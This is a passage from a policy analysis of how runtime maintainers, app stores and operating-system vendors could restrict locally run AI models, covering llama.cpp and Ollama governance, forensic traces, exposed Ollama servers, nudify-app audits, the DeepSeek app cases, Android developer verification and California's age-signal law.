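Ollama used to build on GGML, the library that does llama.cpp's calculations, and switched to llama.cpp itself in version 0.30, according to PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp, GGUF, Adds MLX for Apple Silicon* (2026). Ollama announced that version in June in *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026). On recent Macs, Ollama has a second engine that uses MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, so it could run some models there even if llama.cpp refused them. Ollama also chooses when to adopt each new version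 of llama.cpp, so a refusal written into llama.cpp would reach Ollama's users only if Ollama decided to keep it.

### What the maintainers decide

The maintainers' most important decision is which model designs the program supports. In November 2026, Ollama added Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines, for Apple computers only and promised PC support later, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). PC owners had to wait or find another program. The reason was presumably technical, but a deliberate delay would have affected them in the same way.

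Maintainers also choose the default source for downloads. llama.cpp downloads models from Hugging Face unless the user changes one setting to switch to ModelScope or another host, according to the project's introduction, *Inference of Meta's LLaMA model (and others) in pure C/C++*. Most beginners will never touch that setting. Google gives users of its Gemma models a one-line command that relies on the default. The ModelScope option came from outside the core team. GitLink's *contrib*, a copy of the code change, lists a co-author with an Alibaba email address. Alibaba runs ModelScope, so it seems to have helped add its own hub to the program.

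Ollama chooses which models to include in its official library and hosts the library on its own servers, so removing a model from it works much like removing one from a hub. Removing models may be the most useful thing Ollama can do, given how many apps built on models with their safeguards removed name Ollama in their documentation.

A runtime can show warnings too. *Commit graph*, a copy of Ollama's change log, records a warning added on 27 March 2026 for people whose settings allowed only short conversations. The developers appear to have withdrawn it a day later. They could add a warning about a dangerous model just as quickly, but the warning wouldn't stop anyone from running the model.

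Finally, the maintainers decide whether the program contacts a server. Checking each model against an online list would break the promise on llama.cpp's website, llama.app, not to report usage, and the check would fail whenever the computer was offline. A list built into the program would work offline but would change only when the user installed an update.

### Who writes llama.cpp

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues published an analysis of 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files they altered: code for particular chips, code for particular models, conversion tools, server programs or the core engine. To work out whom each contributor worked for, they checked membership of the project's own organisation, then email addresses, then the employer listed on the contributor's profile, and settled conflicts by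 hand. They also read company announcements, contributors' blogs and project discussions to understand why people took part.

Individual contributors' share of accepted changes fell from about 65% in the project's first quarters to about 30% by 2026. Companies and the core team made up the difference. These shares don't measure how many volunteers take part, and a one-line fix counts as much as a major rewrite.

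By March 2026 the program supported 17 hardware backends, each containing the code for one kind of chip or for a standard shared by several. Nvidia's main backend had received about 800 changes and Apple's about 420. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of their company's main backend, but by 2026 they were making about half the changes to Vulkan, a backend meant to work across manufacturers. One of their additions works only on Nvidia hardware.

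Companies that release models do much less, and usually leave it to others to make the weights run on a laptop. Llama.cpp supported 104 model families, and Lee and colleagues looked closely at the 69 with at least five accepted changes. For the median family, the model's owner had made no changes to the family's code. Owners made 6.7% of all model-related changes, compared with 34.4% by the core team and 30.2% by people whose employer the researchers couldn't identify. Some of those people may work for model companies, so the owners' true share could be higher.

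Gerganov founded the company ggml.ai in June 2023 to support this work. Early investors funded some years of development, but the company had no lasting source of income. In February 2026 it joined Hugging Face, where Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees. The code stayed under the MIT licence. If the chip maker Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will become the team's employer.

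### Influence over defaults and the power to forbid

Lee and colleagues argue that running models at home frees people from cloud companies but gives control to model distributors, hardware vendors and the core maintainers. Hugging Face hosts the models, its staff helped build the tools that convert them to GGUF, and llama.cpp downloads from it by default. The paper describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Michel Callon's term for something everyone has to go through.

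There is good evidence that these companies influence which models work on release day, which hub a beginner's command reaches and which chips run fastest. The evidence that they are "obligatory" is much weaker. A user can change the download site, copy a file from a friend's disk, or run the conversion tool without asking anyone. The study measures engineering work, and its examples of control concern convenience and timing, not anyone being unable to run a model.

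Someone planning a restriction needs to know whether it relies on changing a default or forbidding a model. Changing a default affects people who accept whatever the program offers, probably most users. But the maintainers have almost no means of stopping someone who is actively trying to run a forbidden model.

### Testing a duty to refuse listed models

A law could require runtime makers to refuse any model on an official list. Llama.cpp's maintainers would add the list to their next version. The program would then hash each model file a user opened and refuse to load it if the hash was on the list. As with hubs, exact matching would miss most quantized copies unless their hashes were listed too.

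The MIT licence makes such a rule very hard to sustain. It lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code as long as they keep the licence notice, and the maintainers can't take that permission back for versions they have already released. Anyone who objected to the list could remove it and publish a fork, a separately maintained copy of the project. The fork would differ from the official version in only one small feature, so its makers could easily keep adopting every other improvement.

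Removing the project from its main site wouldn't help much either, because copies of the code are on other sites, including cnb.cool and GitLink, and on many personal computers. The law would also have to cover rival runtimes. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists vLLM, LocalAI and Text Generation Inference as alternatives to Ollama. *llamafile Reloaded* explains that another project, Mozilla.ai's llamafile, can put the runtime and the weights into one file that a user only has to open, and a later rule would not change a file like that.

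Many existing users would not install the new version. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet every day for a year, until February 2026, for Ollama servers that answered requests from strangers. For each of five known security flaws, they tracked the servers running a version older than the fix. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.9% had upgraded at the same address. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and most of the rest were still running old versions. For each flaw, another 882 to 1,796 servers first appeared after the fix was available but ran an older version. The most common version over the year dated from 2024.

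These people had a good reason to update, since the fixes protected their own machines. Few would install an update that took away their access to a model. However, the true rate for home users is probably much higher than 3%, because laptop owners, unlike those who neglect their servers, see update prompts, and because a server that upgraded and also changed address would count as having disappeared.

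The earlier estimate of leverage needs one adjustment here. People who already hold the weights are no longer out of reach, so h drops out, and the share of users who install the new version takes its place:

reduction in use = c × u × m × (1 − s)

- c is the share of the model's users who run it on a program covered by the rule.
- u is the share of those who install a version with the check.
- m is the share of their files that the check recognises.
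- s is the share of blocked users who find another way to run the model.

With invented values of c = 0.8, u = 0.5, m = 0.5 and s = 0.8, use falls by 4%. If only 3% install the new version, as on the exposed servers, use falls by about 0.2%. Even if everyone updated and the check caught every copy, use would fall by only 16%, because switching to a fork or a rival is easy.

The rule might also drive away volunteers who disagree with the list they would have to enforce, and a small project would have to follow the lists of every country that passed such a law. If many users moved to forks, they might wait longer for security fixes. A 4% reduction seems too small to justify these problems, particularly because most of the people the law was aimed at would still have access.

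### What a delay could achieve

Maintainers have more leverage over a model with a new design, because they can decline to write or accept the code it needs.

The refusal would probably not block a popular model for long. Lee and colleagues found that the median model family had needed only five accepted changes, so a capable outsider could often write the support, and the model's developer would have good reason to help. Maintaining that support in a fork is harder, because llama.cpp changes constantly and the fork has to keep up. The llamafile project tried to keep up and still fell well behind. *llamafile v0.10.5* promises that a better way of following llama.cpp will bring new models to users sooner "instead of months" after release.

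A short delay, like Z.ai's before it released GLM-5.3, could be worthwhile if a model is unusually good at hacking and software makers need time to fix the flaws it can find. But a delay imposed through local runtimes would mostly affect people with ordinary computers. A well-funded group could rent graphics cards and run the model on them using the developer's own code. Developers often publish such code, as Meta did for LLaMA.

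Delaying support also has no effect on most derivatives. Further training or removing safeguards normally leaves a model's design unchanged, so a runtime that can load the original can load the altered copy as soon as it appears. Withholding support for the design would also block everyone with a legitimate use for the model. Maintainers would do better to agree on a short pause with the developer before release than to try to suppress a model afterwards.

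One policy that Lee and colleagues recommend would remove even this option. They want developers of large open models to release tested code for at least one type of chip other than Nvidia's, along with conversion scripts. If a government required working runtime support on release day, it could no longer count on a lack of support to slow a dangerous model. Lee and colleagues also propose public funding for runtime maintenance and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how much local AI depends on one company's formats and defaults. All of these proposals are sensible ways to keep open models usable.

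### What runtimes leave on a disk

Runtimes can't do much to stop someone from using a model, but they may record what that person did. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux systems, entered the same ten prompts in each and shut the computer down, then searched a copy of the disk for the conversation.

| How the person used the program | Prompts found | Answers found |
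|---|---|---|
| LM Studio's chat window | All | All |
| Ollama, typing prompts as commands | All | None in the history file |
| Ollama, through another app | None in the history file | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, with the prompt in the launch command | All | None |
| llama.cpp, in an interactive session | None | None |

LM Studio keeps each chat in a readable file with the time, the model's name and the settings. It can also keep copies of documents the user asked the model about, even after the user deletes the originals. Ollama stores a list of the models a user has downloaded, and its server log can show when somebody loaded one. Llama.cpp keeps so little that an interactive conversation may be recoverable only from the computer's memory, captured while the program is running.

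The model file is evidence too. A GGUF file contains details of the model's design and quantization, so an investigator can recognise the model even if someone has renamed the file. LM Studio's folders usually show which Hugging Face account it came from. Where possessing a particular model is a crime, this evidence could matter more than any conversation with the model.

Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp over LM Studio may indicate technical skill and some awareness of forensics. Investigators should be very careful with that inference, because Google directs ordinary Gemma users to llama.cpp in its instructions, and many programmers prefer it for reasons unrelated to hiding anything.

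Murtuza also assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or destroyed files, though a determined criminal may well have done both. The tests used versions from August 2025, before Ollama changed its engine, so some records may have moved or changed since. An investigator also needs the device and the legal authority to search it, so these traces can help explain one person's actions but can't show how many people still use a restricted model.

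The records are also a privacy risk for everyone else. People may tell a private chatbot things they would tell no one else, and anyone with access to the computer might be able to read them. Murtuza recommends that runtime makers offer detailed, tamper-resistant logs as an option for businesses. That seems about right, because an employer can require a particular program on machines it owns, whereas home users who disliked a compulsory log could switch to a fork without one.

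### Ollama servers left open to the internet

A person can sometimes use someone else's runtime. An ordinary Ollama installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the official server package, started with its standard command, accepts them from other machines, and many tutorials tell readers to allow this. Ollama has no built-in login, so a stranger who finds an open server may be able to use its models, add new ones or delete them.

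Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses with an open Ollama server over the year. There were 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. About a quarter appeared on only one day, while a tenth appeared on at least 90. One machine can have several addresses over time, so the total overstates the number of servers.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four decoys online for 84 days to see what strangers do with such servers. Two were at a cloud company and two at a university, and all four imitated Ollama without running a model. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information such as the server's version or which models it had, and most prompts were simple tests, such as multiplying two numbers. Some visitors tried to read password files or install cryptocurrency-mining software. More than 9,000 prompts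 named cloud models, which a real server could have run at its owner's expense.

Of all download requests, 501 (13%) were for models with their safeguards removed. Only 45 addresses made any download requests, so a few people or automated programs could account for all 501. Just 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful material, such as instructions for making drugs.

The study shows that people constantly look for open servers and that a few of them want models without safeguards. Those 19 prompts are not good evidence that open servers are rarely misused. The decoys could at best answer simple sums and a few common questions, so a visitor who wanted real help would have noticed quickly and left.

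Open servers also complicate forensic evidence. If a server accepted requests from anyone, a harmful request in its log does not prove that the server's owner made it. Investigators should check whether the server was open before they attribute logged requests to the owner.

Ollama could make its server package private by default, which would protect new installations. The low upgrade rate suggests that this would do little for old installations. Cloud and hosting companies could reach many of the old ones, because ten such companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' daily observations. These companies can find open servers on their own networks and warn the customers who rent them.

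## Acting through app stores

llama.cpp's maintainers cannot stop people from publishing unrestricted forks, but Apple and Google can keep those forks, or any other runtime, off many phones. Outside the European Union and a few other markets, iPhone owners generally get apps only from Apple's App Store, so Apple decides which runtimes they can install. Android is more open, but most of its users outside China rely on Google Play.

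### How a phone app gets its model

An app that runs models locally includes a runtime, often llama.cpp, in the program its developer submits to the store. That program usually doesn't include the weights, because even a small model can take up a gigabyte or more. The user picks a model from a list, and the app downloads the file from Hugging Face or the developer's server. After that, the app works offline. PocketPal AI, a free app for iPhones and Android phones, works this way and also lets users search Hugging Face for other GGUF files.

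A store's reviewer can examine the app, read its description and try the models it offers that day, but can't know which file a user will load later. If the list of models is on a server, the developer can also change the list without submitting a new version of the app.

| Kind of app | What a reviewer can test | What can change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one fixed model | That model | Little, unless the app downloads new weights |
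| Offers the developer's own list | Every model on the list, given time | The developer can add models |
| Opens any compatible file | The runtime and the suggested models | The user can load almost anything that fits in memory |

### Downloaded code and downloaded weights

Both stores restrict what code apps can download, because a harmless-looking app could otherwise fetch a harmful program after approval. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bar iPhone apps from downloading code that "introduces or changes features or functionality". Google bars apps in its store from downloading executable code from anywhere but Google Play.

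Model weights are data, not code, and the app reviewer has already seen the runtime that uses them. Apple also expects apps to fetch large files, since it tells developers to disclose the size of any extra download needed at first launch and to ask the user before starting it. Distinguishing code from data makes sense for stopping malware, but it does little to restrict a model, because a user can replace a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests with one that rarely refuses them without any change to the app's code.

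Apple's wording for the Mac App Store is stricter. Apps there may not download "additional code, or resources" to add functionality or significantly change the app from what Apple reviewed, which could cover model weights if Apple read the rule literally. But the store gives Apple the least leverage on Macs, because owners can install software without it.

### Rules about what a model produces

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers image and video generators, as well as apps in which a chatbot is a central feature. Developers must prevent their apps from producing banned material, such as content that facilitates child abuse, and give users a way to report offensive output. Coverage depends on what an app generates, so the policy seems to include apps that run a model offline.

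A developer whose app uses one fixed model can test that model before submitting the app. If the app opens any GGUF file, the developer can't test every file or fix the model when a user reports a bad answer. A separate filter inside the app that checks prompts and answers, regardless of which model is running, would be more practical. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) already advises developers on Google Play not to rely only on a model's own safeguards.

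Such a filter would use some memory and battery power, and would block some harmless conversations. But most phone users, unlike desktop users, couldn't avoid it by switching to a fork. Requiring a filter is probably the most useful thing a store could do short of banning apps that open any file.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) point out in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* that Apple has no equivalent policy for generative AI. Apple relies on general bans, such as the one on pornography, and on a rule about chatbots and other software "not embedded in the binary", meaning outside the program that Apple reviewed. Developers are responsible for all such software. They must list it, filter objectionable material and keep underage users away from anything that exceeds the app's age rating. Apple clarified the age requirement in November 2025, according to 9to5Mac.

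It is unclear whether a downloaded model counts as a "chatbot" under this rule. If it does, an app that opens any file on Hugging Face could hardly comply, because its developer would have to list and answer for hundreds of thousands of models. Apple has approved such apps, so it either reads the rule more narrowly or doesn't enforce it against them. Its guidelines also prohibit apps that drain the battery or overheat the phone. A large local model could easily do either, and Apple would have an easier case against an app on those grounds.

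Age ratings have a similar problem. Developers answer questions about an app's content, and parental controls use the resulting rating. If an app can open any file, the honest answer depends on the file, so the safest choice is an adult rating. That rating helps parents who have set up the controls but has no effect on adults.

### What audits of "nudify" apps show about review

Both stores prohibit "nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. These are much easier to test than apps that open any model, since a reviewer needs only a photo and a few minutes. Outside testers have still repeatedly found them in the stores.

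| Who found them | Apple | Google | Removed soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 47 apps | 55 apps | Apple 27 or 28, Google 31 |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | 18 of 46 search results | 20 of 49 search results | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| San Francisco's city attorney, July 2026 | 8 apps | 5 apps | Apple 3, Google 5 |

The January figures come from Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. The group, which investigates technology companies, searched for terms such as "undress" and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of women. It also tested apps from a list supplied by CNBC. It found 64 different apps, 38 of them in both stores, with 705 million downloads in total. The download count greatly overstates the abuse, since many people presumably used the apps for something else. The group also counted apps that only put women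 in bikinis, and some that it judged by their templates because they had no free features to test.

Tech Transparency Project's April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, examined the top ten results for each of seven search terms. About 40% of those apps in each store could undress women or show them in very little clothing. Both stores ran advertisements for such apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more of them. The stores had rated 31 of the apps suitable for minors, though Google said an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets its ratings.

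Daffalla and colleagues tested apps more systematically. They collected 420 apps by searching both stores for "face swap", then tested the 155 that let a user put any face on any body. They tried four pairs of AI-generated images in each app, varying sex and skin tone. All four swaps onto a nude body worked in 109 apps (70%). Another 16 blocked some of the swaps, and 30 blocked them all.

The failure rate was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's policy on generative AI may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the April audit, which covered a wider range of apps and used looser criteria, found almost the same rate in both stores.

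Reviewers who relied on descriptions could easily miss these apps, because none of the 155 advertised itself as a nudify tool. Payment is another obstacle, since the tester had to buy something before using the face swap in 56% of the unsafe apps. Google now tells developers to give reviewers access to every AI feature, including paid ones, and to keep records of the harmful prompts they have tested. Aquino writes that Google also retests apps after approval and has reviewed thousands.

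Some developers don't know what their own apps can do. In the April audit, an app called "Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat" sent photos to xAI's Grok model and returned a topless image. Its developer told the Tech Transparency Project that they had "no idea" Grok could produce such content, and tightened the settings. A developer who lets users choose the model knows even less about what the app will produce.

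Most of the known removals followed reports from journalists, campaigners or officials, although both companies say they also find such apps themselves. UltraViolet (2026), a campaign group, writes that Google later reinstated many of the apps it had removed in January. Reinstating some of them may have been justified, since by April DreamFace and RemakeFace no longer produced nudes, though they still produced images of women in bikinis.

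MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of explicit deepfakes by taking a share of in-app payments. The city attorney's letters gave them 28 days to remove the "nudify" apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). Google removed all five apps named in the letter it received. Apple removed three of eight and told MacRumors that it was in contact with the developers of four others.

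This pressure would work less well against free local runtimes, which earn the stores no commission. The stores' reviewers missed many apps that failed a simple test with one photo, so they are unlikely to do well with runtimes, which are harder to review because their behaviour depends on a file the user picks later.

### The DeepSeek app and its weights

In 2025, regulators in three countries acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's phone app because of how the company handled users' data. The model weights stayed on Hugging Face.

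| Place | Legal basis | What happened to the app |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | It disappeared from both stores on 29 January 2025, a day before the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February and resumed them on 28 April |
| Germany | GDPR, with a notice under the Digital Services Act | Berlin's regulator reported it to both stores on 27 June, and it was still available in August |

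In Italy, DeepSeek told the regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The company itself appears to have withdrawn the app. In South Korea, it accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend downloads while it improved its privacy practices. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone.

On 6 May, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its German apps, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. When DeepSeek did none of these, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to that in the EU. Collecting a fine from DeepSeek would have been difficult because it has no office in the EU, whereas both app stores have European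 companies that a regulator can act against.

The stores had to consider the notice but did not have to agree with it. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August, Google had said it didn't intend to remove the app and Apple had not replied. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, lists the case under a heading about a "requested" block, which suggests that the regulator had not obtained one by the end of the year.

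Google may have had a reasonable legal argument. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls the notice a shaky way to enforce data protection law and argues that the GDPR's chapter on sending data abroad does not apply to this case. Under European regulators' own guidance, a person giving data directly to a foreign company is not a "transfer" covered by that chapter. A store would need to settle this question before calling the app clearly illegal.

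The app disappeared where DeepSeek cooperated but not where it refused, so a notice to a store seems to be a weak substitute for a binding order, at least when the illegality can be disputed.

These cases are poor evidence on whether an app store can suppress an open model, because none of the regulators was trying to suppress one. The problem they had identified was that prompts went to China, which doesn't happen when someone runs DeepSeek's weights at home. Few people who lost the app could have run the same model, though, because R1, which made the app famous, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 336 GB at 4 bits per weight. DeepSeek also released much smaller models trained on R1's answers, some of which fit on a phone, but the website was a far easier substitute for the app.

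### China's use of stores to check paperwork

Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required app stores to check that apps are registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AI services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023.

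Rules in force since September 2025 also require app stores to ask whether an app offers AI-generated content and, if so, to examine the developer's material on how it labels that content.

Reviewers can do these checks at approval because they look for documents rather than predict a model's answers. The system also has wide reach because Google Play does not operate in mainland China, and Android users there mostly use stores run by phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi, which must follow the same rules.

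The registration rules fit less well when an app opens any model file. They assume that a company provides an AI service to the public, and it is unclear who that would be when the user supplies the model. Someone with a computer can still download weights from ModelScope without using an app store.

### Age checks by stores in the United States

Several American states have passed laws requiring app stores to check users' ages. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed that year. Under these laws, a store must establish each account holder's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell the app's developer the user's age group.

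The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. On 23 December 2025, a federal judge blocked it as a probable violation of the First Amendment, comparing it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer. Texas appealed. The ruling does not determine whether other states' laws are valid, and a higher court can reverse it. Anyone relying on one of these laws should therefore check whether it is in force.

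Even a valid law would only partly restrict local models, because a parent consents to an app, not to each file the app might later open. A 15-year-old with permission to install a model runner could load a model with its safeguards removed, unless the app used the age information to limit which models it would run. California's approach, which has the operating system supply an age signal, could also cover software from outside the stores.

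### Alternative stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let iPhone users install apps from other stores. In the EU, developers can also offer apps from their own websites, and Japan allows alternative stores too. In June 2026, Apple changed its guidelines to refer to "some markets and certain platforms" instead of naming the EU and Japan, according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

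Apple still reviews these apps through a process called notarization, but it applies fewer rules. It still bans downloaded code and excessive heat and requires honest age ratings and age limits on chatbots, but it does not ban pornography. In February 2025, the alternative store AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, a pornography app, to European iPhone users. Apple objected publicly but said it had to allow the app.

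A model runner that Apple rejected because of what its models might say could probably reach European users in the same way, but one rejected for downloading code could not. A regulator who wants an app off every iPhone in Europe would therefore have to approach the alternative stores too, or rely on a law that binds the developer. Removal from Apple's store would still reduce use, because many casual users would never install a second one.

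### Phones compared with computers

Desktop users rarely need an app store to run a model, because they can download a runtime from its maker's website. Apple and Microsoft both run desktop app stores, but removing a runtime from either store would inconvenience few people.

Phone users can also use a model without installing an app. They can open a hosted provider's website, and some web pages can load a small model and run it in the browser. Apple's guidelines recommend the open internet to developers who dislike its rules.

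An app store's leverage over a model depends on how many of the model's users are on phones. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to run a small model that nobody has yet, 200 of them on phones and 800 on computers. Both stores remove every app that can open the model, which blocks 180 of the phone users. If half of those find another route, 90 people go without, which is 45% of the phone users but only 9% of the total.

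That share is close to zero for the most capable open models, because they are far too big to run on a phone. App stores are better able to limit what a child can easily install than to keep a strong hacking model from a criminal group.

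## Acting through operating systems and chip makers

An app that no store will carry can still run if the device's operating system allows it to be installed from another source. Operating-system vendors can also stop installed programs from running. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook used to distribute apps to its staff, because Facebook had also used it to give members of the public an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps stopped opening on employees' iPhones until Apple restored the certificate the next day.

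### How a system decides whether a program may run

Most of these controls start with code signing. The developer computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the developer. Before running the program, the operating system computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. The check fails if even one byte has changed.

A valid signature shows who signed a program but not whether it is safe, so vendors add other checks. Apple notarises a Mac program by scanning it for malware and issuing a digital ticket if it finds none. Windows checks reputation, so a new file from an unknown publisher triggers a warning even if it is harmless. On Android, Google is now introducing developer verification, which requires publishers to prove their legal identity.

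| System | What it checks by default | What the owner can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| iOS | A signature that traces back to Apple, on every app | Very little |
| Android | A signature, which can be the developer's own, and increasingly registration with Google | Turn on an option for unregistered apps, after a delay |
| macOS | A registered developer's signature and notarisation, for downloaded apps | Approve the app in the settings |
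| Windows | The reputation of the file and its publisher | Usually click past the warning |
| Linux | The distribution's signature on packages from its own collection | Install software from anywhere else |

Smart App Control, a stricter check that is active on some Windows 11 computers, blocks unknown programs without allowing exceptions for individual apps, though the owner can turn the whole feature off. People can also compile a program on their own Mac or PC, so a fork of llama.cpp doesn't need Apple's or Microsoft's approval to run there.

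### Why these checks miss the model

An app's code signature covers the program and any files packaged with it. A GGUF file that the user downloads later is data, so the operating system does not check who made it. The same signed copy of LM Studio can load Qwen's original model or a derivative with the safeguards removed, and its signature is valid in both cases.

When a model comes inside a signed app, changing its weights breaks the app's signature. The vendor could block that app and the model with it, but someone could copy the weights out and load them in another program.

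Windows and macOS also include malware scanners that compare files with lists of known threats, and Microsoft or Apple could add a model's hash to its list. This would detect copies already on people's disks but, like hash matching on a hub, would miss most quantized ones. Windows users can also tell the scanner to ignore a folder.

In August 2021, Apple announced a similar plan for photos, under which iPhones would compare those bound for iCloud storage with hashes of known child abuse images. Critics warned that governments would ask Apple to look for other material too, and it abandoned the plan in December 2022. Scanning for banned models would raise the same objection. The case for scanning is strongest for models that are illegal to possess, as some will be in Britain once the new offence takes effect.

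### Android's developer verification

Until recently, anyone could sign an Android app with their own key and publish it outside Google Play without telling Google who they were. Under the new rules, a developer who wants unlimited distribution must prove their identity and register each app. Developers who register outside Google Play pay $25. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, the rules are meant to stop people from quickly returning with another anonymous app after Google removes their malware.

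Android's developer verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. For now they cover only apps from an initial seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Apps downloaded directly from a developer's website are not yet affected. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, writes that Google will start extending the rules to every country in January 2027, beginning with the same seven distributors and expanding over several months to every source, including sideloaded apps and open-source catalogues.

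They apply to certified devices, meaning those that Google has approved to carry its apps and services, if they run Android 7 or later. Most phones sold in mainland China are therefore outside the system. Google has also left several exceptions:

| Exception | Conditions |
|---|---|
| "Advanced flow" for experienced users | A one-time setup with a restart and a one-day wait |
| Limited account for students and hobbyists | No fee or government ID, but a maximum of 50 devices |
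| Google's developer tool, ADB | Meant for developers who are building and testing apps |
| Devices managed by an employer | The app comes from the organisation's own store |
| Countries under sanctions | None, because Google does not run the check there |

The advanced flow is the most important exception for people who want an unregistered model runner. To use it, they turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and confirm their identity with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Forsythe (2026), who manages Android app safety at Google, explains in *Android developer verification* that Google designed the delay to disrupt scams in which a caller pressures a victim into installing malware.

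The delay should also put off people who are only slightly curious about a model. But users have to wait only once per Google account, and the setting carries over to a new phone. If they choose to allow unregistered apps indefinitely, they then see only a warning before each installation.

Keverenge cites a poll in which 82% of respondents called the process overkill or said it made Android less open. They read an Android enthusiast site, so they are probably far more likely than most people to install apps this way. According to Pogorelec, Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. Very popular apps dominate that figure, so it doesn't show how many small apps for running models are registered.

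Verification can give regulators a developer's name, but it does not restrict models directly. Google says it collects no information about an app's content or functionality, so a registered app can still open any GGUF file its developer allows. If someone publishes a fork of a model runner without the safety filter that a store requires, the authorities could ask Google who registered it. A developer who wants to stay anonymous can distribute an app only to 50 devices or to users who have turned on the advanced flow.

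Developer registration could also give Google more leverage over apps outside its store. If Google cancelled a developer's registration, new users could no longer install the app the normal way from any source, and existing users could update it only through the advanced flow or the developer tool. Without updates, the app would still run the models it already supports, but not newer ones that require an update. Google says the system is meant to combat scams and malware, and it is unclear whether the company would ever cancel a registration because of what a model can produce.

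### Models that come with the device

Vendors can also influence which models people use by supplying one themselves. Apple's Foundation Models framework, introduced in 2025, lets apps use a language model of about 3 billion parameters built into the operating system on recent devices. The model takes up roughly 0.75 GB at the 2 bits per weight Apple described at the time. Developers pay nothing per request and don't have to add a model to their app.

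In return, they accept Apple's terms, which prohibit uses such as generating pornography and trying to get round the model's safeguards. The framework also applies Apple's safety filters.

Google's equivalent is AICore, an Android system service that keeps one copy of its small Gemini Nano model for all apps to share. Developers must follow Google's policy on prohibited uses. Google also limits how much an app can use the model, and allows it only while the app is open on the screen.

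Microsoft's Foundry Local is much less restrictive. It downloads and runs models from a catalogue curated by Microsoft, which includes other companies' open models, each under its own licence. Developers can also convert other models to run in it. Microsoft can remove a model from the catalogue, but this has about as much effect as Ollama removing one from its library.

Apple and Google can replace or withdraw their built-in models through an update, a power no one has over open weights. The user of an app that relies on a built-in model cannot swap in another file.

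Built-in models probably reduce the use of unmanaged ones mainly by changing what app developers do. Someone building an email app that summarises messages has little reason to include llama.cpp and ask users to download 2 GB of weights if the phone already has a suitable model. Over time, fewer people would have a program that can open any model file. There seem to be no public figures on how large this effect is.

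A built-in model's influence is unlikely to extend to people who want something the model won't do. A user looking for sexual role-play or help with an attack gains nothing from a convenient model that refuses, and a programmer may need a larger model.

### California's age signal

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, gives operating systems a legal duty that could affect model runners from 1 January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis of a later bill to amend the Act, sets out how it works:

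1. When a parent sets up a device for a child, the operating system asks for the child's age or date of birth.
2. The system turns the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. An app's developer must request this signal when someone downloads and launches the app.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age bracket, unless the developer has clear and convincing information that it is wrong.

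Nobody has to show identification, so the signal is only as accurate as the parent's answer. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. An operating-system vendor that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for a wrong signal or for what an app developer does with it. That makes the duty fairly cheap for large vendors. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the bill's backers, according to Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*.

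The Act does not require model runners to block any model, but it affects them through other laws that depend on what a developer knows. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, gives operators extra duties towards users they know are minors. A developer who receives an "under 13" signal can no longer claim not to know that the user is a minor, and may offer that user only a short list of tested models.

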